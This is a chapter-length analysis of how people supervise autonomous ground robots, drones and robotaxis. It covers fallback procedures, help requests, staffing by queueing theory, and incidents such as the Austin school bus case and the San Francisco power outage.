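Eide and Holt propose a fixed sequence for any exception, which they call a *fallback ladder*. The robot secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits for human intervention. If the robot skips the sequence and the problem resolves itself by chance, the event still counts against the robot's record. This rule is sensible because a lucky outcome, such as a gust blowing a cable off the track, is no evidence of what the robot will do next time.

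This order of steps suits a care robot carrying a tray better than the power company's machines. At a fallen cable, the robot should send the alert before it withdraws, since the withdrawal might fail. It should also reverse only over ground it has just crossed, because there may be a second cable. A drone cannot wait indefinitely, so it needs a further step for when its battery runs low and nobody has answered.

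*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) divides recovery into stages according to who handles the problem. A robot first tries to solve it alone, within a maximum time and number of attempts. It may then ask another robot for help. For example, a ground robot facing a flooded dip could ask a drone to look for a dry way round. If the problem remains, it passes to software that coordinates the fleet, and finally to a person.

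The ladder brings a person into every exception, while the layered design may never do so. The layered design spares the supervisor many trivial alerts, but its time limits add up. If the robot has two minutes, its neighbour three and the fleet software five, she may first hear of a problem after ten minutes. The two designs can work together if the robot notifies her at once and requests a decision only when the other robots cannot help. Some exceptions, including any suspected cable, should go directly to a person.

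Qin and colleagues report that their design contained failures better than designs that divide each robot into several software agents. That comparison doesn't show whether asking another robot first is better than asking a person first.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending a system's autonomy only when each part of its assurance has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named owner for escalation. Any plan for unexpected events can be checked against these requirements. "The robot handles bad weather safely" meets none of them, but it would meet all three if rewritten as "In winds above 50 km/h, the robot parks and alerts the supervisor on duty."

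### A lost link, minute by minute

Suppose one of the company's drones loses its link while inspecting a line 3.6 kilometres from its dock. It has 14 minutes of flying time left and cruises at 12 metres per second, so in still air it needs 5 minutes to get home. The company allows 2 minutes for landing, including a second attempt, and keeps 4 minutes in reserve, so the drone must start back with at least 11 minutes left. It could hover for 3 minutes first, but the company allows only 1.

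Suppose the wind has risen since take-off and blows from the dock at 6 metres per second. The drone's speed over the ground falls by half, and the flight home takes 10 minutes. After hovering for a minute and flying home, it would land with 1 minute of battery left instead of 4. It should go to a landing place 2 minutes away that the company has already checked. The software has to repeat this calculation throughout the flight, because a fixed instruction to return home would ignore the wind.

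On the same afternoon, a ground robot loses its link in a dip in the north track.

| Time since the last message | Drone | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Stops inspecting and backs away from the line | Slows to 0.5 metres per second, unless it is in a no-stop zone |
| 10 seconds | Hovers clear of the line | Stops, or leaves the no-stop zone first |
| 1 minute | Flies to the dock or the checked landing place | Drives to the nearest approved parking place and turns on its lights |
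| 10 minutes | Is on the ground with its motors off | Goes back once, by up to 200 metres, to where the signal last worked |
| 30 minutes | Waits for staff to collect it | Stays parked until staff arrive |

The ground robot has more time, but it also needs power. If it has 400 watt-hours left and its lights and radio use 25 watts, it can stay visible for 16 hours, which is long enough for a winter night. In the EU, the manufacturer would have to confirm that the Machinery Regulation allows even these short drives without a working supervisory function.

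A rail crossing needs a separate rule. At full speed, the robot takes 8 seconds to drive over a 12-metre crossing. It may start only if it has received a message within the last second, and it must keep going if the link then fails. The control room starts a 30-second timer when the robot reports entering the crossing. If the robot hasn't reported from the far side when the timer ends, the supervisor calls the railway to stop the trains. This works even if the robot has lost all power, because the missing report triggers the call.

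If the link comes back halfway through a fallback, the drone should continue to its landing place until the supervisor explicitly takes back control. Otherwise an intermittent signal could make it turn around repeatedly until its battery is too low to reach either destination. A fixed plan also lets the supervisor tell helicopter crews where the drone is probably going, even when she cannot see it.

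### Setting the threshold for an alarm

Several of these triggers need a numerical threshold. If the robot stops whenever there is the slightest chance of a cable, it will hardly inspect anything, but if it waits until it is nearly sure, it will drive over some cables. The table gives invented results for 10,000 thin objects on the tracks, of which 50 were cables. It compares the two kinds of error by counting each missed cable as a number of false stops.

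| Robot stops if the cable score is above | Cables missed | False stops | Total cost if one miss equals 100 false stops | Total cost if one miss equals 1,000 false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 50 | 1,050 | 10,050 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 300 | 600 | 3,300 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 2,500 |

If one miss counts as much as 100 false stops, the best of the three thresholds is 0.5, and if it counts as much as 1,000, the best is 0.2. The head of field operations should choose this ratio, because it is a judgement about how much inconvenience a danger to people justifies. If he keeps the supplier's default, he accepts the ratio it implies without having seen it.

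In general, the robot should stop when the probability of a cable is greater than 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of false stops that are as bad as one miss. With *k* at 100, it should stop at a probability of about 1%. A raw score is rarely a true probability, so this threshold doesn't correspond to a score of 0.01. In the invented data, only 2 of the 1,202 objects with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 were cables, or about 0.17%. The engineers have to measure how scores relate to probabilities, using staged cables and ordinary branches.

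The best threshold also changes with the weather. If cables are ten times as common after a storm, the robot misses ten times as many at each threshold. This has almost the same effect on the total as multiplying *k* by ten, so a threshold of 0.5 in a calm week should drop to 0.2 after the storm.

Even with the threshold lowered to 0.2, the robot misses one cable because the software gave it a low score. Only an independent source, such as the network's fault data, is likely to catch that cable. False stops also use up people's attention. If each takes a supervisor three minutes, 1,500 of them take 75 hours. She also sees about 31 false alarms for every real cable.

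## How a machine asks a person for help, and how many people that takes

Each time a robot stops because it is unsure, it needs a supervisor's time. The operator has to decide in advance what the supervisor will see, which answers the supervisor can give, and what the robot does if no answer arrives. The operator also has to put enough supervisors on shift, and the number needed depends on how often the robots request help and whether they all request it at once.

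### One request from start to finish

Suppose one of the power company's robots comes to a dark plastic sheet across the gravel at pole 17. The sheet may have blown off a trailer, or somebody may have laid it over a hole. The robot stops and follows this procedure.

| Step | The company's rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot asks if it still can't identify the object after 15 seconds | A dog or a blowing bag has often gone by then |
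| What the supervisor sees | The place, the reason for stopping, pictures with their times, any crew nearby, and the robot's proposed plan | She has just been looking at a different robot |
| Permitted answers | "Stay", "take the mapped detour", "turn back" or "can't tell" | She can't see what is under the sheet, so she can't allow the robot to drive over it |
| Time limits | The request goes to a second supervisor after 1 minute; an answer expires 20 seconds after she sends it | The first supervisor may be busy, and the scene may change |
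| No answer | The robot carries out its fallback and keeps asking | Silence must never count as approval |
| Escalation | "Can't tell" goes to the nearest crew leader, and a possible cable goes to the network engineer | They can find out what the pictures don't show |

The supervisor can't tell what is under the sheet. The request goes to a crew leader two poles away, who lifts a corner and finds a trench. The robot has waited eleven minutes, but the supervisor has spent only one minute on its request.

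"Can't tell" has to be as quick to choose as the other answers. If it opens a long form, a busy supervisor will be tempted to guess.

Several driverless-vehicle companies described similar procedures in letters to a US senator. Motional wrote that its vehicle stops, reports the situation and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace with another path. If this doesn't solve the problem, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it. May Mobility mentioned controls that stop a vehicle from carrying out expired commands.

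The companies differ most in what their vehicles do when nobody answers a request for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, told California's regulator that its cars wait until an agent deals with the request. Waiting is harmless in a parking bay but blocks other traffic if the car has stopped in the middle of a junction.

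### What seven companies disclosed to Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies answered by letter, and his office compared their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published that March. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

May Mobility's reason was that such figures aren't standardised, so comparing companies could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but not to publishing a figure with its definition. Motional did give a partial figure, reporting that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that its software got better at one problem, but not whether total requests fell.

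Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride even if they are never idle. Within that limit, the cars could be asking a short question on every ride or a long one on every twentieth.

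Waymo describes the agents' work as advice rather than control. The agents answer specific requests, and the driving software can use or reject each answer. They don't watch the cars continuously, so the ratio of 43 vehicles per agent doesn't mean that each agent monitors 43 vehicles. If a car's software doesn't detect its own mistake, it won't send a request about it.

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A specially trained Event Response Team in the US handles collisions and dealings with the police. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped vehicle. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica at low speed, an agent in Michigan called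 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Other companies set different limits on what their remote assistants can do. Tesla told the senator that its assistants can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving rather than remote assistance.

### A quarter of a second on the network

Markey's staff focus particularly on *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. They report the following one-way figures.

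| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance, but still treats the variation between companies as a serious risk.

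This concern seems overstated for a stationary machine. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres during a half-second round-trip network delay. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to study the picture and answer, the same person covers 28 metres. The power company should therefore measure the time from taking the picture to acting on the answer, and make the robot check its path again before it moves.

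The senator asked about the time from a vehicle's request until a human starts dealing with it, and from the human's response until the vehicle acts, but the published figures describe only the network.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate and was preparing legislation on remote assistants' location, qualifications, latency and reporting. His staff were arguing for regulation, which influenced what they emphasized. Their strongest argument is for compulsory reporting, because regulators can't judge whether a control room has enough people without knowing how often vehicles request help and how long they wait for it. In his letter to NHTSA, the senator also accepts that remote assistance is an important safety backup, although it can introduce new risks.

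### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed a wrong answer on 12 January 2026. Every company later assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Just before eight that morning, the empty car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

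There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered.

The board's preliminary account doesn't explain the agent's answer or give a probable cause. Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against using agents abroad.

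The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of vehicle or a bus with its lights off. "Are the stop arms out?", with a "can't tell" option, would have been harder to misread.

Waymo told CBS News, for *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that none of the Austin incidents had caused a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. It cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, against at least two dozen by its own cars. Waymo's cars may do better, but there are far more human drivers, so these totals don't show who passes a stopped bus more often per encounter.

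Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency is questioning whether the recall worked.

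### Which questions a remote person may settle

The assurance that a vehicle rejects dangerous advice is plausible for some advice. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the software can detect the van and reject the path. But the Austin car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

An operator should therefore consider what still protects people if the answer is wrong. In Austin, the wrong "No" removed the car's only reason to stay where it was, while a wrong "Yes" would have made it wait briefly. Operators should require stronger evidence for an answer that lets a machine proceed than for one that keeps it waiting. With a school bus, the car could wait until the stop arms fold in.

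The supervisor must also be able to answer from what she sees. For the power company, these two conditions lead to different rules for different questions.

| The robot's question | Can pictures answer it? | Who may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dark patch a shadow? | Usually | One supervisor; the robot still checks for a drop |
| Is this a branch or a cable? | Sometimes | One supervisor may say "cable"; "branch" also needs a clear report from the network's fault data |
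| Is the cable dead? | No | Network engineer, after the crew has tested it |
| Has everyone left the work area? | No | Crew leader |

The rule in the second row will cause delays, because most thin objects are branches. The company could relax the rule in a calm month, when no line has a reported fault, and restore it before a storm.

The company can also test a supplier's claim that the robot rejects bad advice. In a staged run, with a dummy on the track and an engineer ready to press the stop button, a supervisor deliberately gives the wrong answer. If the robot drives on, the company knows that the supervisor's answer is the last protection in that situation and can limit who is allowed to give it.

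### Fan-out

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing software agents mainly means allocating people's attention rather than issuing commands. The same is true of a control room. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve *fan-out*, and estimate it with a simple formula.

Fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time per request) + 1

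Suppose a robot runs for 38 minutes between requests and each request takes the supervisor 2 minutes. She can help 19 other robots while the first one runs, so she can supervise 20 in total.

Twenty is the maximum, because it assumes that each robot stops just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one, all day, without a break. Real requests overlap. If running and answering times vary randomly around the same averages, each stopped robot in a group of 20 waits about 6 minutes on average for the supervisor's 2-minute answer, and three or four of the 20 are stopped at any moment.

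The 2 minutes must include everything she does for the robot. When she switches from a drone above a pylon to a robot in a ditch, she needs time to work out where the robot is and what it was doing. A demonstration in which she handles one machine at a time will leave out this switching time.

The formula also counts only problems that a machine reports. If the operator has to look for problems the software missed, she can serve fewer machines.

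### A queue for 40 machines

The power company has 40 machines. Each runs for 38 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, so it makes 1.5 requests an hour, and all 40 together make 60. One supervisor can answer 30 an hour. The fan-out formula gives two as the number of supervisors needed, but both would have to be busy every minute, so if a queue formed, it would never clear.

Queueing theory gives the wait for larger teams. The standard model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that answering times vary randomly around 2 minutes. The *load*, *a*, is the number of supervisors that the work would keep fully busy, here 60 ÷ 30 = 2. For *c* supervisors, the chance that a new request finds all of them busy is B ÷ (S + B), where:

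- B is (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)
- S is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1

With three supervisors, B is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4 and S is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. The mean wait is that chance multiplied by 2 minutes and divided by (*c* − *a*), which gives 0.89 minutes, or about 53 seconds. With four supervisors, the mean wait falls to about 10 seconds.

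| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Wait longer than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Nearly certain | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds | About 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds | About 1 in 40 |

When four supervisors are idle half the time, that idle time keeps waits for help short. Sending one home would make waits longer, and the average wait understates the effect. With three supervisors, about ten requests an hour wait longer than 2 minutes. A delay that long is less of a problem for a parked ground robot than for a drone flying into a headwind.

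These are only the people at their desks at any one time, so the rota needs more. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. With those breaks, keeping three desks staffed takes 3.4 people, not counting cover for lunch.

Suppose a storm triples the requests to 180 an hour. Four supervisors can answer only 120, so at first the queue grows by one robot a minute. It levels off when roughly a third of the robots are standing still, because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests. The supervisors then see a stable number on their screen and may think they are coping.

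The calculation also treats requests as independent, which is least realistic in a storm, when one flooded dip can stop every robot on the track within minutes.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars sent a surge of confirmation requests when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The backlog of requests left some cars waiting in congested streets.

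The rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for human help rose well above the normal level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for this data at a conference with the regulator three weeks before it provided the timeline.

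SFCTA, the county transport authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It appears to have counted stops as vehicles, though one car could stop several times. Waymo also says that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

Waymo also points out that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The public can't judge from this figure how serious the stops were, because Waymo hasn't disclosed how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off would count toward the 96%.

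City records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another before more units could get in. SFMTA thinks the records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

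Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move the driverless cars themselves, while the city documented at least four. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals in total, which is consistent with the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops.

The surge also affected city dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A fire crew blocked by a robot should never have to wait behind the robots' own requests for help, so the power company needs a separate number for first responders, answered during a storm by someone with no other duties.

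Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the outage an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline supports his view, since the lights had been failing for five hours before the surge, and the company began sending cars back to the depot at about 3 pm only because its own buildings had lost power.

Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars were still on the streets after new rides ended, and any heading for the depot may have met more dark traffic signals on the way.

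Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that its current rulemaking should address. SFMTA wants compulsory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. The city has the better argument, because an earthquake could cause a much larger surge than this power cut. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings similarly thinks the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance. A California bill, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), would set requirements for remote assistants and for local technicians who deal with incidents.

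### Four remedies for a surge

The power company can use the same queueing model to compare its options for the storm, with 180 requests an hour and four supervisors on shift. The grouped row assumes that 120 of the requests share a few causes and that one 2-minute answer settles ten of them. The ranking row assumes that 36 requests an hour are urgent.

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Main weakness |
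|---|---|---|
| Four reserve supervisors | Mean wait about 20 seconds | They must be trained and logged in before the queue builds |
| Ranking by urgency | Urgent requests wait about 43 seconds; the rest still fall behind by 60 an hour | A robot may misjudge its own urgency |
| Grouped answers | 72 answers an hour; mean wait about 20 seconds | One mistake reaches ten machines |
| 20 active machines instead of 40 | 90 requests an hour; mean wait about 1 minute | Half the inspections have to wait |

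*Reserve staff* work well for a storm forecast a day ahead. They help less in a sudden event, because a supervisor who needs 45 minutes to reach her desk arrives after the queue has levelled off with a third of the fleet stopped. At San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the outage, Waymo declined to disclose when it would increase its operational capacity, according to SFCTA.

*Ranking* should be in place every day because it takes little effort, though it only decides who waits and doesn't reduce the work. The order should depend on what the machine is blocking and how long it can hold its position, so a drone with nine minutes of battery comes before a robot on the roadside verge. Machines may also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were obstructing other robotaxis, so clearing a jam might require freeing particular cars first.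 A system that treats each car's request separately won't show the agent which car to free first.

*Grouped answers* remove most of the work when many machines ask about the same thing. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to ask about dark traffic lights at each junction, as its product director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should help a lot in the next power cut, but not when the requests have a cause that nobody has prepared a message for.

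A grouped answer should also be limited to facts that are true for every robot receiving it. "The power is out in this district" applies to every junction in the district, but "this junction is clear" applies to only one. At the power company, one person can tell ten robots that the side track has flooded, but not that the thin black objects in front of them are branches, because each robot is facing different objects.

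*Running fewer machines* is the only one of the four options that works without extra staff or knowing the cause. It is also the one a manager will put off longest after a storm. The robots have an advantage over robotaxis here because most can park nearby without first crossing a public junction.

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The power company could instead monitor how long requests wait, because the wait grows whatever causes the surge. If the mean wait over the past ten minutes exceeds 2 minutes, the shift leader starts no new runs. If it exceeds 4 minutes, she parks the robots with the least urgent inspections until the wait falls below 1 minute. She should be able to do this without asking the head of field operations, who may be busy.

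## When and how a person steps in

An *intervention* is any human act that stops, redirects or takes over a machine. Intervening is harder when the machine has not requested help, because the person must first notice that something is wrong. Control room operators can answer every request promptly and still miss the most dangerous machine, because a robot that misclassifies a fallen cable as a tyre mark does not send a request.

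### Pausing, stopping, vetoing, redirecting and taking over

A supervisor can intervene in five ways, which differ in what they need from the radio link, the screen and her training.

| Intervention | What it does | Link | Display | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the machine, which keeps its task and continues when she releases it | One short message | Position and a recent picture | Knowing where it is unsafe to wait |
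| Stop | Ends the task; the machine stays halted until someone checks and restarts it | One short message | Enough to see the danger | Using it without hesitation |
| Veto | Rejects a plan before the machine starts it | The plan must arrive early enough for her to object | Planned path, with crews marked | Recognising a bad plan |
| Redirect | Sets a new route or destination; the machine still drives itself | A few messages; a delay of some seconds is tolerable | Current map of the new route | Knowing who else uses that route |
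| Take over | She controls the movement directly | Continuous video and commands, with a short, steady delay | Wide live view, speed and age of the picture | Regular practice with that type of machine |

To someone nearby, a paused ground robot looks the same as a stopped one, but it can drive off as soon as a remote operator clicks "resume". A drone pauses by hovering and stops by landing at a suitable spot, because cutting its motors in the air would drop it on anyone below.

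A veto suits detours along tracks that the company has already signed off, because the machine will take them unless someone objects.

Taking direct control is the most demanding way to step in. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) identifies delay and the driver's limited awareness of the surroundings as the main difficulties. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) predicts that delay will remain a bottleneck and proposes an interface through which people give a vehicle commands instead of steering it. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analysed remote driving on streets in Las Vegas, found that drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. Supervisors who rarely drive a robot will therefore probably drive it badly.

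In an emergency, the operator should stop a ground robot first and decide what to do next while it is stationary. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar order for road vehicles, in which the remote operator takes over only after the vehicle reaches a safe state, usually a standstill.

### Eight seconds for a robot, four for a drone

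Whether a person can prevent a collision depends on how much time is left and how much time she needs. Suppose a robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker 12 metres away, and its software has failed to detect him. Suppose also that a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards a cable 60 metres away. The times given below for noticing and deciding are assumptions.

| | Ground robot | Drone |
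|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Link delay, both ways | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noticing (assumed) | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Brakes or motors start to respond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time used | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Distance left | 3 metres | None; it hit the cable 2 seconds ago |

At the braking rates used earlier for the north track, the robot needs another 1.1 metres to stop on dry gravel and 2.25 on wet, so in the rain it stops 75 centimetres from the worker. If he is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, they meet after about 4 seconds, before the supervisor can stop it.

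No reasonable amount of operator training would save the drone. If it can slow down at 5 metres per second squared, it has to fly at less than about 8.7 metres per second for the operator to have time to stop it within 60 metres, assuming she can see a thin cable on video from that distance. The drone has to handle the hazard on board, using mapped lines, a minimum distance from them and a detector that triggers braking without waiting for a person.

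Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control of a self-driving car. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis they cite, of 520 cases from the literature, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported a total of 1,143 takeovers, and their average times were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

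A supervisor may need more than the five seconds assumed for noticing and deciding, even though the drivers' averages were shorter. The drivers were sitting in the car, had only one vehicle to deal with and received an alert. A supervisor who is looking at another robot gets no alert when the software has missed the worker, so her noticing time has no obvious upper limit. Some drivers also took much longer than average, and Liang and colleagues warn against basing time budgets on the mean.

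Touching the controls quickly doesn't prove that the person has understood the situation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and pressed the switch sooner, but awareness explained little of the variation in when drivers began to control the car consciously.

The power company can measure how long its supervisor takes to notice a hazard and decide what to do by pushing a dummy onto the track during ordinary shifts, without warning her. An engineer stands beside the robot, ready to stop it. On wet gravel, the supervisor has 5.5 seconds to notice and decide. If she takes longer in three out of twenty attempts, the company can't count on her to protect people at that distance, even if her average is four seconds. It should slow the robot down near crews or fit a better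 detector.

According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observes that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. But she cites research suggesting that even a motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Operators' manual skills also fade from lack of use. When they do have to take over, something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person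 to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of later experiments, found that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. People also miss problems the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts and beginners both make these mistakes, and neither simple practice nor instructions prevent them. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, where nobody gets hurt, so the rates may differ in a real control room. The findings are still a strong reason not to rely on telling supervisors to concentrate.

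A person supervising several machines can be occupied with one when another needs to be stopped, as happened at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia on 27 May 2019. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers with guidance from an experienced colleague. One dozer stopped pushing, and the operator switched the main screen to it to look for the fault. Meanwhile, another dozer reversed into a crewed 120-tonne excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the dozer kept driving towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several times. It stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

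The two people in the control room were doing their job, because someone had to check the faulty dozer. The system did not give them or the dozers' software the excavator's position, and the view of the whole area shared a screen with other information. A more attentive operator might have spotted the excavator in a small camera window, but the mine should not have relied on an operator noticing it.

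How busy supervisors feel is also a poor guide to how many machines they can watch. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports experiments that changed the number of drones a person handled. When the number changed by four, workload stayed level or fell after increases and tended to rise after decreases, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease, but the differences in workload had begun to disappear. A shift leader who adds eight robots after a storm and asks the supervisor whether they are coping may therefore get a sincere but misleading answer.

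The same caution applies to surveys. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people who had run simulated searches estimated how many drones a person could manage well with and without software advice. Their answers can help designers, but a company shouldn't base its staffing on them.

*FleetScape* (2026) used a better test for this purpose. Each participant supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate sessions, with the order varied between participants to reduce the effect of practice. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask participants about the situation, and collected workload ratings afterwards. The power company could do the same in a simulator by blanking the screen and asking a supervisor which robots are moving, which one is nearest a crew and what it will do next. A supervisor who can answer for six robots but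 not for ten should watch six.

The company can also make watching less monotonous. Supervisors could switch every half hour between watching moving machines and answering requests, and the company could stage a hazard on most shifts so that they regularly see one. Even with these changes, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would leave supervisors too little time to step in.

### Triggers that oblige a supervisor to act

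Many procedures require supervisors to "intervene if necessary", but sensible people can disagree about what that means. As a result, instructors can't mark a trainee's decision as right or wrong, and auditors can't tell from the log whether a supervisor should have acted. After an accident, everyone will agree that intervention was necessary, so the rule is useful mainly for blaming the supervisor.

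A *mandatory trigger* names something the supervisor can observe, what she must do and how quickly. The company should first automate every trigger that software can measure reliably. For example, a robot should pause by itself when its pictures reach the control room more than two seconds late. This leaves the supervisor with situations that software may have misread or that she learns about from people.

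| What the supervisor sees or hears | What she must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A person within 15 metres ahead of a moving robot that isn't slowing | Stop it | 5 seconds |
| Anyone on site says "stop" or waves at the camera | Stop it, then ask why | 5 seconds |
| A possible cable, smoke or moving water in the robot's path | Stop it | 5 seconds |
| A planned route through ground where a crew has reported working | Veto the plan | Before the robot enters |
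| She can't explain what a machine is doing | Pause it, unless it is in a no-stop zone | 10 seconds |
| She hasn't checked a moving machine's live picture for 15 minutes | Open the picture and confirm the next part of the route | 1 minute |

A supervisor's deadlines start when the evidence appears on her screen or comes over her radio. The company has to test whether supervisors can meet them while overseeing their usual number of machines. If they can't, the company should reduce that number instead of blaming individuals for being slow.

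These triggers set a minimum. The supervisor may intervene earlier for any reason, and her manager shouldn't count a needless stop against her. Otherwise she will wait for proof, and by then the eight seconds may have passed. She may depart from a trigger if following it would clearly cause more danger, but must then explain why.

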